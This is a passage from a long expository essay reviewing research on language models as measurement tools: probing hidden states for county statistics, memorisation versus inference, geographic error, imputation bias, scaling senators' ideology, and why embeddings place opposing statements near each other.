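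To avoid needing labels for the target statistic, Buckmann and colleagues then trained a small neural network on the hidden states and true figures for a dataset's other statistics and tested it on the target. It usually did worse than the language model's written answers. A network trained on unemployment in the UK and Europe also did worse, on average, at predicting unemployment in US counties. The hidden states therefore don't seem to encode "high" and "low" in a way that carries over reliably from one statistic to another.

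The method worked once the researchers added the model's own written answers as labels for the missing statistic. The network then beat those same answers by 0.07 on average, which is possible because some of the errors in the answers are random. If a model sometimes answers "2%" and sometimes "4%", but answers "4%" somewhat more often for poor counties, a network trained on thousands of answers learns the tendency and averages out the noise. It can't remove consistent errors, so if the model rates every county in Appalachia too low, the network will too.

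Another experiment trained the probe on the 50 states and the District of Columbia, then used it to estimate figures for counties. Statisticians often need such estimates because many agencies publish figures for states but not for the areas within them. The probe's estimates were more accurate than the written answers on most statistics. In the United States they were also more accurate than simply giving every county its state's figure, though in Germany that simple method did well on many statistics.

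The probe's ranking of counties by population was worse than random. One possible reason is that populations, unlike rates, are totals, so they are generally smaller for counties than for states. The great majority of counties have fewer people than Wyoming, the least populous state, so the probe had to make estimates far outside the range of its training data.

### Remembered or inferred

If a written answer matches a county's population to the last digit, the model has almost certainly memorised the figure, because no general impression of a place would yield it. When an estimate is only roughly right, it is harder to tell whether the model inferred it or imperfectly remembered one or more published figures. *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025), a Federal Reserve study of national statistics, found that models recalled some recent figures precisely and older ones less well. Some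 errors mixed a figure's first published value with later revisions, and others mixed neighbouring periods.

One comparison by Buckmann and colleagues helps to separate the two. They also fitted the probe to a generic prompt that contained only the place and year, such as "Orange County, California in 2019". The model can't be trying to recall a particular statistic there, because the prompt doesn't name one. For companies, the probe did equally well on most statistics with either prompt, which suggests that it was reading a general profile of each company. For counties and the other regions, naming the statistic helped, so the hidden state also contained something specific to that statistic, which could be a memory of the figure or an inference about it.

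Rarely published figures are a cleaner test. *Platonic Representations for Poverty Mapping* (Murugaboopathy, Jerzak and Daoud, 2025) used a wealth index from household surveys in about 60,000 African neighbourhoods. Researchers must register to get the full data, so few web pages are likely to contain the figure for a given neighbourhood. A language model received only a location and a year and wrote an estimate with its reasons. A second model turned this text into numbers, and a ridge regression predicted wealth from them. These predictions accounted for 67% of the variation in wealth, compared with 63% for predictions from satellite images and 77% for predictions from both.

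This is good evidence of inference, but some of the accuracy comes from the random split, which puts neighbourhoods from the same country in both training and test data. When Murugaboopathy and colleagues held out whole countries, every method lost accuracy. The satellite method fell from 63% to 45%, but the language model's estimates remained useful.

Testing a model on figures from after its training rules out recall. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) argue in *The Memorization Problem* that no other test of forecasting is sound, because an accurate answer about a period covered by the training text could come from either skill or recall. In their experiments, models told to ignore later information still used it. Hiding names and dates also failed, because the models worked them out from other details. Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026), in *ChatMacro*, asked ChatGPT for real-time forecasts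 of US inflation. These were largely inaccurate and stale, although its simulated forecasts of past periods had matched standard methods.

A test of this kind on counties would have to measure change, because most counties that were poor in 2019 are still poor. A model that had learned only the 2019 figures would rank counties almost correctly for 2026. The probe predicted population change less accurately than any other county statistic, even for a year within the training period.

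Researchers can also check whether estimates are most accurate where the model's recall is best. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) ran this check on a system that predicts a monthly index of American consumer confidence. The language model could estimate the index to within 2.2 points on average from news and prices with the dates removed, so the system's accuracy may have come from memory. But among the months with the largest changes, the system improved on a forecast of no change by 1.63 points in months the model couldn't recall and by only 0.17 in months it could. If memory had produced the accuracy, the improvement would have been larger in the months the model could recall. A researcher could similarly divide counties by whether the model's written answer reproduces the official figure, then compare the probe's accuracy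 in the two groups.

The populations the model writes are mostly remembered, and the probe's estimates for obscure statistics are probably mostly inferred. Either kind can be evidence about the world. A remembered figure is as good as its source but soon goes out of date. An inferred figure can cover places that nobody has measured, but it will be wrong wherever a place differs from others that writers describe in the same way.

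### Poor and little-described places

Both memory and inference depend on how much people have written about a place. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) measured this for scholarly references and found that recall rises along an S-shaped curve with model size and how often the topic appears in the training text. Below a certain point on the curve, models fill in a template with invented details. Their bunched answers about counties could be similar, with models giving a typical figure instead of the real one.

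Language models make larger errors for poor countries. *WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) asked 20 models from 2023 for 11 World Bank statistics about each of some 200 countries. The average error was about 1.5 times as large for Sub-Saharan Africa as for North America, and the 15 countries with the lowest errors were all rich. The gap was smaller in *GeoLLM* (2023), which trained GPT-3.5 on 10,000 labelled places. The model's errors in estimating wealth were about 11% larger for the poorer half of places.

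Errors in a consistent direction do more harm than larger errors in both directions, which tend to cancel out in an average. *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* (2024) found consistent errors in how models rated places. The ratings were too low for infant mortality in South and Southeast Asia and for population density in Africa and India, though the same models could give the populations when asked for the numbers. An aid agency that used the ratings to decide where to send midwives would tend to send too few to South Asia.

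More recent models still have trouble with local figures. *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) tested 13 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on local knowledge of US counties. None reached 15.5% on the numerical questions, while the best got 56.8% on questions drawn from local news and online forums. A model can get nearly every figure wrong and still put most counties in the right order, so these results are compatible with the correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 in the Bank of England study.

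Gao and Thebault-Spieker (2026) found in *Is Your Chatbot a Tourist or a Townie?* that models did worse on rural areas when the questions came from news reports, but worse on dense cities when the questions came from social media, where slang and long conversations caused difficulty.

*NaijaFacts* (November 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 correctly answered 97.7% of questions about the politics of 54 African countries and 95.8% of those about culture, but only 26.0% of those about statistics. The model did no better on questions about Nigeria's 2006 census than on questions about 2024 figures, although writers had had eighteen more years to cite the census. *NaijaFacts* suggests that the problem is the form in which the statistics exist. Someone who judged the model by its knowledge of capitals and presidents would badly overestimate how well it could fill in a table of birth rates.

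### Filling gaps and finding relations

Buckmann and colleagues tested whether hidden states help with imputation, which means filling gaps in a table. They hid between 10% and 50% of the values in one, two or five columns and estimated them with three standard methods. They ran each method with the table's other columns alone, then again with 25 added numbers summarising each place's hidden state. Adding the hidden states improved the estimates in all five datasets and cut the average error for US counties by 14%.

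This is useful for a map or a first guess about a county. It may not always be worth doing, since *OpenEstimate* (2025) found that leading models' estimates of population statistics were often no better than estimates from a few real observations. But this accuracy doesn't make the filled-in table safe for studying how two columns are related.

In an invented example, a researcher wants to know whether mortgage arrears fall as income rises. Four large counties report both figures, but four small counties report only income, because too few people there have mortgages. In the large counties, arrears fall by one percentage point for every extra $10,000 of income. In the small counties, arrears are 2% everywhere because local banks know their customers and renegotiate early, but nobody has recorded this.

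| Income per person | Large county, recorded | Small county, true but unrecorded | Small county, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| $50,000 | 3% | 2% | 3% |
| $60,000 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| $70,000 | 1% | 2% | 1% |

The probe learned from the large counties, and its estimates reflect what people generally write about poor places and debt. In the filled table of eight counties, arrears fall by a full point for every $10,000 of income, compared with half a point in the true figures. The filled table also seems to offer twice as much evidence, but its four estimated rows only repeat the pattern in the recorded ones. It no longer shows that the relation disappears in small counties, which is the finding that would have interested an economist.

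A test like Buckmann and colleagues' would miss the problem because it hides recorded values at random, and here those all come from large counties, for which the estimates are perfect. Real gaps are seldom random, because agencies tend to lack figures for small, poor and remote places, which writers also neglect.

The problem is older than language models. *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation* (2025) warns that filling gaps by regression makes the filled values less varied than real ones, and biases them if the regression's assumptions are wrong. Language models add assumptions that the researcher can't inspect. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) found a mild case of the problem when it asked six models to estimate life satisfaction. Their estimates varied too little, though they broadly reproduced how the spread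 of life satisfaction changes with income when all countries are pooled. They were less reliable about how strong that pattern is in each country, so a researcher comparing countries could wrongly assume that the general pattern holds equally in each one.

*Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026) therefore judges each method by how far it shifts a regression coefficient, as well as by how close the filled values are to the true ones. In one of its tests, dropping the incomplete rows shifted the coefficient by only 0.004, while filling them with a standard machine-learning method shifted it by 0.058 and gave confidence intervals that contained the true value only 64% of the time. The researcher with eight counties would also do better to estimate the relationship from the four recorded ones and limit the conclusion to large counties, or to get the real figures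 for a couple of small ones.

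## How conservative a senator is

Researchers can check a probe's estimate of a county's unpaid mortgages by looking up the figure or collecting it, but no such figure exists for how conservative a senator is. Political scientists have to infer it from senators' votes, their donors or the opinions of people who follow politics, and these sources sometimes disagree. When a language model rates one senator as more conservative than another, researchers can only compare the rating with these measures.

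Ideology is also hard to define. O'Hagan and Schein (2024), in *Measurement in the Age of LLMs*, cite a catalogue of hundreds of definitions. They argue that people use such words successfully in conversation without agreeing on a definition, and that a fluent language model can too. If so, researchers could measure ideology without first turning text into word counts.

### Votes, activists and donors

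The most widely used measure is DW-NOMINATE, which grew out of work by the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal. It is based on roll-call votes, in which Congress records how each member voted. The method assigns a position to every member and to the two sides of every vote. It assumes that members tend to choose the side closer to them, and finds the positions that make the recorded votes most probable. It uses only who voted with whom, not what the bills were about. Positions on its main dimension run from −1 to 1, and researchers interpret them as ranging from liberal to conservative because well-known liberals and conservatives end up at opposite ends.

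Two other measures rely on what people think of senators. In April 2021, the political scientists Daniel Hopkins and Hans Noel had 1,110 political activists compare pairs of senators, then used the answers to build a scale of perceived ideology. Adam Bonica's campaign-finance scores estimate politicians' ideology from who donates to them, on the assumption that people give to candidates who share their views.

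DW-NOMINATE measures senators' behaviour, but only on questions that come to a vote. The activists' scale measures reputation, and the campaign-finance scores measure reputation among donors.

### Five thousand pairs of senators

Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions*, tested whether ChatGPT-3.5 could provide another measure of how conservative senators are. When asked to rank all senators at once, ChatGPT often refused or returned incomplete or inconsistent lists, so they had it compare two at a time. The 102 senators of the Congress that sat from January 2019 to January 2021 make 5,151 pairs, and ChatGPT compared each pair three times.

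The prompt gave both senators' names, parties and states and asked which was more liberal, "based on past voting records and statements". For pairs of Republicans it asked who was more conservative, because when asked which of two conservative Republicans was more liberal, ChatGPT often replied that neither was liberal. ChatGPT usually answered with a few paragraphs, and a second prompt extracted the name. Between the Democrats Ed Markey and Cory Booker, it chose Markey as more liberal, mentioning his work on the Green New Deal, and described Booker as "often seen as a moderate", which is about his reputation rather than his votes or statements. Wu and colleagues warn that such an explanation may not reflect how ChatGPT made the choice.

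They turned the answers into a scale with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and is also used to rank players from the results of their matches. Each senator i has a position λ_i, and

log( P(i beats j) / P(j beats i) ) = λ_i − λ_j

The senator whom ChatGPT picks as more conservative "wins", so a higher λ means a more conservative senator. Suppose that Markey's λ is −4.1 and Booker's is −3.0. The difference is 1.1, so the odds that ChatGPT picks Booker as more conservative are e^1.1, or about 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. If a third Democrat is another 1.1 above Booker, the difference from Markey is 2.2 and the odds are about 9 to 1. To estimate λ from ChatGPT's answers, a program looks for the 102 values that best fit all 15,453 of them, counting a tie as half a win for each senator. Wu and colleagues then rescaled the values to run from 0 to 1.

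The three rounds gave nearly identical scales, with correlations of at least 0.997, so the order of the senators is reliable, but the distances between them are less so. If ChatGPT's answers formed a perfectly consistent ranking, the best fit would push the senators infinitely far apart, because no senator would ever lose a comparison to one ranked lower. Wu and colleagues used a corrected method that keeps the values finite, but the gaps between neighbours would then depend heavily on ties, inconsistent answers and the correction itself.

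Comparing senators in pairs takes many more prompts than rating them one by one. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) notes that human judges give more reliable results when they compare pairs than when they rate items directly, but that studies of language models have seldom compared the two methods properly. O'Hagan and Schein asked GPT-3.5 directly for numerical scores for a whole list of senators. Because each score could depend on those before it, they repeated the prompt with the list in random orders and averaged the results.

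### How much of the agreement is party

Both methods agree closely with the voting record when all senators are pooled, and less closely within each party.

| Correlation with DW-NOMINATE | All senators | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, pairs | 0.967 | 0.838 | 0.649 |
| O'Hagan and Schein, direct scores | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.72 |

O'Hagan and Schein acknowledge that the high overall figure comes largely from how easily every method separates Democrats from Republicans. A little arithmetic shows how largely. Take an imaginary Senate with 50 members in each party. On the voting scale, Democrats average −0.4 and Republicans 0.5, and the standard deviation within each party is 0.15. If a model's scores have the same averages and the same spread, then

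overall correlation = 0.9 + 0.1 × correlation within each party

A model that put the members of each party in a random order would have an overall correlation of 0.90. One that gave every Democrat one score and every Republican another would reach 0.95. An overall correlation of 0.967 corresponds to about 0.67 within the parties, close to what Wu and colleagues found for Republicans. Their prompt stated each senator's party, so ChatGPT didn't need to know anything else about a senator to get the overall pattern right.

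The correlations within parties are still respectable. If scores in each party roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.649 means that ChatGPT would put two randomly chosen Republicans in the same order as their voting records about 72% of the time. For Democrats, with a correlation of 0.838, it would do so about 82% of the time. ChatGPT's choice therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2.6 for two Republicans and 4.4 for two Democrats, as evidence of who has the more conservative voting record. As with the cities, the method is most accurate on comparisons that people can already make without it.

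### Sanders, McConnell and Grassley

Senators' ranks on ChatGPT's scale differed from their DW-NOMINATE ranks by 8.3 places on average. Nine of the ten largest differences were among Republicans. Mitch McConnell, then the majority leader, was the 38th most conservative senator by his votes and the 2nd most conservative on ChatGPT's scale. Chuck Grassley was 48th and 8th, and Lindsey Graham was 45th and 11th.

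Bernie Sanders is the clearest case in which the voting record is misleading. ChatGPT and the activists both rated him and Elizabeth Warren as the most liberal senators, but DW-NOMINATE puts Warren and Kamala Harris at the liberal end and Sanders closer to the centre. Sanders sometimes votes against Democratic bills because they don't go far enough, while Republicans vote against them because they go too far. DW-NOMINATE uses only the votes, not the reasons for them, so these votes move Sanders's score slightly towards the Republicans.

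McConnell and Grassley are harder to judge. Wu and colleagues attribute such differences to senators' public stances on Donald Trump, his policies and his nominees, such as Grassley's vocal support for Brett Kavanaugh's Supreme Court appointment. If journalists and voters increasingly used "conservative" to mean "loyal to Trump", a model trained on their writing would rank Grassley highly even if his votes hadn't changed. DW-NOMINATE, by contrast, puts Mike Lee and Rand Paul at the conservative end.

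Wu and colleagues calculated partial correlations to find out which measure ChatGPT's scores resemble most. Each one shows how closely the scores agree with one measure after accounting for what the other two predict.

| | Votes (DW-NOMINATE) | Activists' perceptions | Donations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All senators | 0.441 | 0.621 | 0.300 |
| Democrats | 0.578 | 0.592 | 0.334 |
| Republicans | 0.467 | 0.678 | −0.360 |

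The scores reflect both behaviour and reputation, but reputation has the higher figure in every row. (The negative figure for Republican donations has no obvious explanation, and it comes from only about 50 senators.) A second test supports this. When Wu and colleagues used ChatGPT's scores to predict the activists' scale, adding DW-NOMINATE made no significant difference, but adding ChatGPT's scores to DW-NOMINATE improved the prediction a great deal.

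So the scores are better evidence of how people who follow politics closely see a senator than of how the senator votes. A researcher might reasonably prefer them for studying why a primary challenger attacked Grassley, but the voting record would be better for predicting the next budget vote.

### Whether the model copies existing scores

Wu and colleagues claim that ChatGPT does not simply repeat existing measures. They acknowledge that its training text included those measures, since ChatGPT could define them correctly.

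ChatGPT did not simply copy DW-NOMINATE, because it ranked the Democrat Joe Manchin as more conservative than the Republican Susan Collins, while DW-NOMINATE shows no overlap between the parties. It probably didn't copy the activists' scale either, because Hopkins and Noel published their results in 2022 and ChatGPT's training text ended in September 2021. The activists and ChatGPT more likely agree because both had learned from the same news and commentary.

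But a model can repeat other people's judgments without copying published scores. Journalists often describe someone as "one of the most conservative members of the Senate", and a model that had learned only such phrases would produce a sensible scale that matched no published one. That scale would still be useful for measuring reputation, but producing it would be much less impressive than combining votes, speeches and statements into a judgment, as Wu and colleagues suggest models may be doing.

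Scales for single issues are a better test, because political scientists had not built any for gun control or abortion. Most sessions of Congress hold no votes on gun control, and the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, gives nearly all Democrats a grade close to zero. Wu and colleagues repeated the procedure, asking which senator was more likely to support gun control. Across all senators, the new scale was close to the ideology scale in reverse, with a correlation of −0.943, but the correlation was weaker among Republicans (−0.684) and among Democrats (−0.570). Sanders, who represents a state with a hunting tradition, moved to the middle of his party. Mark Kelly, whose wife Gabby Giffords survived an assassination attempt, moved from the middle to near the top. Among Republicans, the new scores accounted for 21% of the variation in NRA grades, while DW-NOMINATE accounted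 for almost none.

NRA grades may also have been in the training text, so Wu and colleagues tested the gun-control scores on a vote that could not have been in it. In 2022, 15 Republican senators joined the Democrats to pass the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, a gun-control law. Among the 45 Republicans compared, the scores predicted who voted for it, even after allowing for DW-NOMINATE. A score 0.1 higher on the 0-to-1 scale meant about 8.6 times the odds of voting for it, though with so few senators the plausible range is about 1.7 to 43.

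The test rules out recall of the vote itself, but ChatGPT may only have repeated what reporters had already written about each senator and guns. The test also compared the scores only with DW-NOMINATE, which combines every issue and so would probably do badly on guns alone. Older NRA grades, which were also available before the vote, would have been a harder baseline to beat.

### A political direction in hidden states

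Researchers can also get a political scale from a model without asking it for one. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for one in the hidden states of three open models with 7 billion parameters each. They prompted the models to write a statement by each of 552 politicians, almost all from the Congress that Wu and colleagues studied. They then fitted linear probes to predict DW-NOMINATE scores from the output of each attention head, a small component of a layer (Llama-2 has 1,024 heads).

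The best single probe in each model had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the voting record, and averaging the best 32 raised this to between 0.86 and 0.89. More flexible, nonlinear probes did no better overall. Probes trained on shuffled scores reached only about 0.15.

As with cities, shuffling the scores is too easy a control to beat, because it also removes the differences between groups, here the parties. In a Congress split evenly between two parties whose scores don't overlap, a predictor that gave every Democrat one score and every Republican another would have a rank correlation of 0.87. The probes' correlations are about the same. The probes may well order members within each party, but a correlation pooled across the parties can't show whether they do.

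Kim and colleagues were more concerned that the models had memorised the scores, which are on many web pages. They therefore applied the probes trained on politicians, without further training, to 400 news outlets, prompting the models to write as each outlet. The predictions had rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.80 with ratings by Ad Fontes Media, which has a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning analyst judge each article. Memorised scores for politicians couldn't have produced these correlations. But the public also associates outlets with parties, so the probes could have found a direction for party rather than for degrees of conservatism.

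The researchers added the direction to the models' internal numbers while the models wrote essays on nine issues. The further they pushed towards the conservative end, the more conservative the essays were, with a correlation of 0.61 in Llama-2 and just under 0.4 in the other two models. Very strong pushes made the text incoherent.

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) trained probes directly on party, using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress and a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. When asked which party a tweet's author belonged to, the model was right 64.4% of the time. A probe on its hidden states gave a randomly chosen Republican tweet a higher score than a randomly chosen Democratic one 94.5% of the time. The two percentages measure different things, and many tweets contain no hint of party, but the gap between them resembles the gap between probes and written answers for county statistics.

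Pushing Llama along Tam's direction also showed that the direction captures more than how conservative a senator is. Given the prompt "Medicare for All would", the model praised universal insurance when pushed left, but when pushed right it predicted a nightmare for taxpayers and invented a quotation from a real Republican congressman. Removing the direction did not make the output reliably neutral. Hu, Yang and colleagues warn in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that a single political axis can confuse several concepts. Party, ideology, tone and a habit of citing certain people could all lie along the same direction, because they usually go together in American politics.

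### Tone, party and names as shortcuts

If a model relies on one of these correlates instead of ideology itself, its ratings will be right on average but wrong when the correlate and ideology don't match. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology* (Chatterjee, 2026) measured one such shortcut in 9,830 news articles that experts had labelled as left, centre or right. It estimated how far a more positive tone towards a topic moved the label, controlling for the topics each article covered. For Donald Trump, going from a fairly negative to a fairly positive article moved the experts' labels to the right by 0.14 of a category, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The same change moved GPT-4o mini's labels by 0.26 and Llama 3.3's by 0.32. Further training on the labelling task reduced GPT-4o mini's shift to 0.16.

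Llama 3.3 also rated the tone, which may have inflated its own figure, but that can't explain the result for GPT-4o mini. The size of the effect had little to do with how accurate a model's labels were, so a researcher who checked only accuracy would miss it. A model that shows this effect would tend to misplace a conservative who criticizes Trump.

Names can have a similar effect. In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal*, Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) gave an OpenAI model 1,075 posts by the leaders of Spain's three main parties, with identifying names removed. The model judged each post while playing various invented people, first with no author named and then with each leader named as the author. On a scale from −1 to 1, support for the posts fell by 0.10 when the prompt named Pedro Sánchez or Alberto Núñez Feijóo, and by 0.19 when it named Santiago Abascal, who leads the radical-right party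 VOX.

*Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) used the same idea on a larger scale, putting the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 political sentences. Yeste and colleagues report that the name shifted how models classified a sentence, and fictional names shifted it less. They also cite research in which adding a party to a statement, or a news outlet's name to an article, changed how models labeled the same text.

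These experiments concern judgments of text, where a name distracts from what the text says. A researcher who asks about a senator wants the model to use what it associates with the name, so the shortcut is harder to separate from the knowledge. The effect of the party label is easier to isolate, because Wu and colleagues could have repeated some comparisons with the party left out, or with the wrong one. If "Susan Collins (D-ME)" came out much more liberal than "Susan Collins (R-ME)", part of her position on the scale would come from the label. Checking her score against her voting record could not reveal this, because a senator's real party is nearly always a good guide to how they vote.

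### Scales with no benchmark

These problems are manageable for American senators because researchers already have good scales and can see where the model departs from them, but this also means they don't much need the model. The model would be most useful for local councillors, government agencies or past public opinion that nobody surveyed, where its answers are hardest to check.

In early 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency, which Trump had set up in January, began dismissing large numbers of federal employees. Researchers wanted to know whether it was targeting agencies that people saw as liberal. The best survey of how federal executives saw the agencies was from 2014, and the dismissals would have affected the answers to a new one. *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (Wu, 2025) instead used three models released before the dismissals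 to compare 123 agencies by ideology, two at a time. The resulting scales correlated at 0.80 to 0.90 with the 2014 survey. More liberal agencies were more likely to lose staff, even after controlling for budget and size.

Wu then built a scale that nobody had measured before, of how far people perceive each agency as an institution that produces or spreads knowledge. The National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health scored near the top. Agencies with high scores were also more likely to have layoffs, with ideology held constant. Wu acknowledges that the scale has no benchmark. The score may measure this perception, or it may pick up something else that the top agencies share, such as having been the subject of hostile articles before 2025. Either would predict the layoffs.

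A newer model can look more trustworthy on existing benchmarks without being more trustworthy on new scales. Di Leo, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping (A)Ideology*, had GPT-3.5 choose the more right-wing of every pair of European parties from their names alone. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, repeated this on 347,801 pairs. The average correlation with expert placements was 0.844 for GPT-6 Luna, a current model, compared with 0.772 for GPT-3.5. Denney and DiGiuseppe caution that the placements were public before these models were trained, so the newer model may agree with them more partly because it recalls them better.

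A model might agree with experts for reasons other than recall. Zeng (2025), who worked on the European study, notes that GPT-3.5's scores matched experts' and voters' placements better than they matched party manifestos. She suggests that the scores measure how people perceive parties rather than what the parties propose, and that models and experts may rely on similar cues and share biases. If they do, a model could agree with experts even about new parties that no expert had yet rated, without placing those parties accurately.

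The reputations a model has learned also go out of date. Denney and DiGiuseppe had models rate countries on 53 indicators of democracy, and all the models did worse on ratings that had changed since the previous year. In the Spanish study, right-wing characters ranked the three leaders in an order that matched polls of right-wing voters up to June 2024, when the model's training text ended, but matched polls from 2025 less well. This lag may help a researcher who wants to know how people saw something before a shock, as it helped Wu with the agencies, but it won't help one who wants to know where a party stands now.

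Researchers have proposed several ways to make an unmeasured scale more credible:

- **Validating on neighbouring scales.** Wu and colleagues checked the procedure on ideology before using it for guns. This shows that the procedure can work, but people write far more about senators' ideology than about most other things one might want to measure. With county statistics, what a network learned from some statistics did not transfer reliably to others. A neighbouring scale is a fairer test if writers have given it about as little attention as the new one.
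- **Predicting later behaviour.** The 2022 gun vote is the best example. Such a test excludes recall of the outcome, but the layoffs show its limit: several different scales may predict the same behaviour, so success doesn't establish which one the researcher has measured.
- **Checking consistency across sources.** O'Hagan and Schein had GPT-3.5 rate up to 250 tweets by each senator as well as the senators' names. When the model first set aside tweets that weren't ideological and explained its ratings, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.94 across all senators. Party inflates this figure too, and a bias of the model's own would affect both sets of scores.
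- **Restricting when to use the method.** Wu would use a model in place of experts only if there is a substantive reason to expect the quality to matter, and only if a survey was possible beforehand but isn't now. The first condition guards against trying prompts until one happens to predict the outcome. The second makes it more likely that the training text contains the relevant perceptions.

A small amount of human judgment would add more than any of these, even after a shock. Wu suggests surveying experts now, though this check would be imperfect because they already know which agencies lost staff. That knowledge matters less if each comparison is between two agencies where both had layoffs or neither did. For example, knowing that the National Science Foundation and the Department of Education both had layoffs does little to help an expert decide which one people saw more as a knowledge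 institution. If the experts' choices on a few hundred such pairs mostly matched the model's, the new scale would have some support independent of the layoffs it was built to explain.

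## Whether two ideologies are close

"Close" has no agreed meaning when it describes two ideologies or movements. They may share ideas, people, money or a past, or writers may merely mention them together, and a model's rating of 8 out of 10 doesn't show which. By contrast, political scientists broadly agree on what a scale from liberal to conservative is for, even when a senator's votes and reputation suggest different positions on it.

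### Five meanings of "close"

In the most obvious sense, two ideologies are close if they share doctrine. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026), a survey of research on political language, describes an ideology as a stable system of core values that people apply to different topics. A researcher can compare two doctrines by listing policy questions, finding each movement's answers in its programme and counting the matches. The researcher also needs to compare the movements' reasons, because two movements can oppose the same dam on opposite principles.

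Movements can also share members. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, use two measures of how far groups of people overlap. Jaccard similarity is the number of people in both groups divided by the number in at least one. The other measure is PMI applied to people instead of words, and rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

NPMI(A, B) = PMI(A, B) / −log P_AB

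P_AB is the probability that a randomly chosen person belongs to both groups, so 0 means that the overlap is what chance would produce.

A third meaning is that the two ideologies share allies or funding, which leaves records such as donations and joint candidate lists. A fourth is that they share a history, which a historian can trace through founders and splits. The last is that writers often mention the two together, and a researcher can count how often they do.

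In a hypothetical country of two million adults, a movement called the Land League wants to divide large estates among tenants, and another called the Hearth Union wants to preserve traditional village life.

| Meaning | Measure | Result | Close? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared doctrine | Answers to 40 policy questions | 10 match | No |
| Shared members | Lists of 4,000 and 1,500 members | 45 people on both | Depends on the measure |
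| Shared funding | Ten largest donors of each | 6 in common, all opponents of a dam | Yes |
| Shared history | Founding documents | Both left the same party in 1998 | Yes, once |
| Named together | A million news passages | 200 passages, where chance would give 2 | Very |

The membership lists alone support two answers. The League and the Union share 45 members, under 1% of the people in the two groups combined, so the Jaccard similarity is 0.008. But chance would produce only 3 shared members, and the NPMI is 0.25. The Jaccard similarity is the useful figure for judging whether a typical League member also belongs to the Union. The NPMI suggests that something draws a few people to both.

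The last row is the least informative, though a model's training reflects it most directly. If an opponent accuses the League of being a front for the Union in 150 of the 200 passages, and the League denies it in another 30, both the accusations and the denials raise the count.

### Why vectors put opponents together

People who disagree about an issue use much the same words to discuss it. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) gives an example with three statements. The first is that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics. The second reverses this view by changing two words, and the third expresses the original view in different words. A standard embedding model, which turns whole sentences into vectors, gave the first statement a cosine similarity of 0.87 with its opposite and 0.82 with the statement that agreed with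 it.

Blair and colleagues split such a difference into two parts:

similarity to the agreeing statement − similarity to the opposing one = stance part + wording part

The total here is −0.05. If the stance part were +0.10 (an invented figure), the wording part would be −0.15. Cosine similarity weights both parts equally, so the part with the larger magnitude determines which statement is nearer.

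They tested four embedding models on 11 sets of real political opinions, in which 1,462 participants had written their own views and rated other statements. Given two of those statements, a model was right if it put the one the participant preferred nearer to the participant's own text. For a harder test, GPT-4o rewrote 875 real opinions in two ways, first keeping the view and changing the words, then keeping the words and changing the view. Guessing would be right 50% of the time on either test.

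| Embedding model | Real statements | Rewritten statements | Rewritten statements, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 48.3% | 80.0% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 26.7% | 78.7% |
| BGE-large | 59.2% | 6.3% | 32.8% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8% | 8.2% | 27.4% |

The modest success on real statements seems to come mostly from shared wording, since people who share a view tend to use similar words. When view and wording conflicted, two of the models nearly always placed the opponent's statement nearer. Real text seldom contains conflicts this sharp, so 6.3% is not an estimate of how often the model is right in ordinary use.

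The extra training used invented statements in which wording and stance conflicted. It helped every model, but two of them still did worse than guessing. Another method kept the vectors unchanged and used participants' votes on a topic to learn which combinations of numbers in the vectors reflected stance. With sentence-T5-XL, this method was right 77.6% of the time on real statements and 81.1% on rewritten ones. The vectors therefore already contained information about stance that the cosine alone did not show.

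Two movements could appear close in a language model only because their names are similar, as with two obscure parties that both have "People's Front" in their names. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found no consistent grouping of politicians by ideology in vectors derived from models' outputs. Politicians who shared a first name were often more similar than members of the same party, probably because the models had little specific information about some of them. Some pairs did make political sense, such as Jeremy Corbyn and Jean-Luc Mélenchon. Donald Trump and Nicolás Maduro also came out as similar, which the paper attributes to ideology or rhetorical style, though style seems more likely.

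An often-repeated accusation linking two movements brings their vectors closer because it mentions them together, as in the passages about the League. Deleting every passage that mentions both might not separate the vectors, because critics may also use the same words, such as "extremist" and "backward", for each movement. Similarly, when Karkada and colleagues deleted the direct links between months, the months kept their order in the embeddings.

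The result also depends on which label the researcher chooses. If the Union's members call themselves "villagers" and only their opponents write "Hearthers", the vector for "Hearthers" will reflect how opponents write about the Union. Comparing the vectors for the two labels would show how much of the association depends on who is writing. If the League is near "Hearthers" but far from "villagers", the closeness mostly reflects what opponents accuse the Union of.

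### Two informal readings

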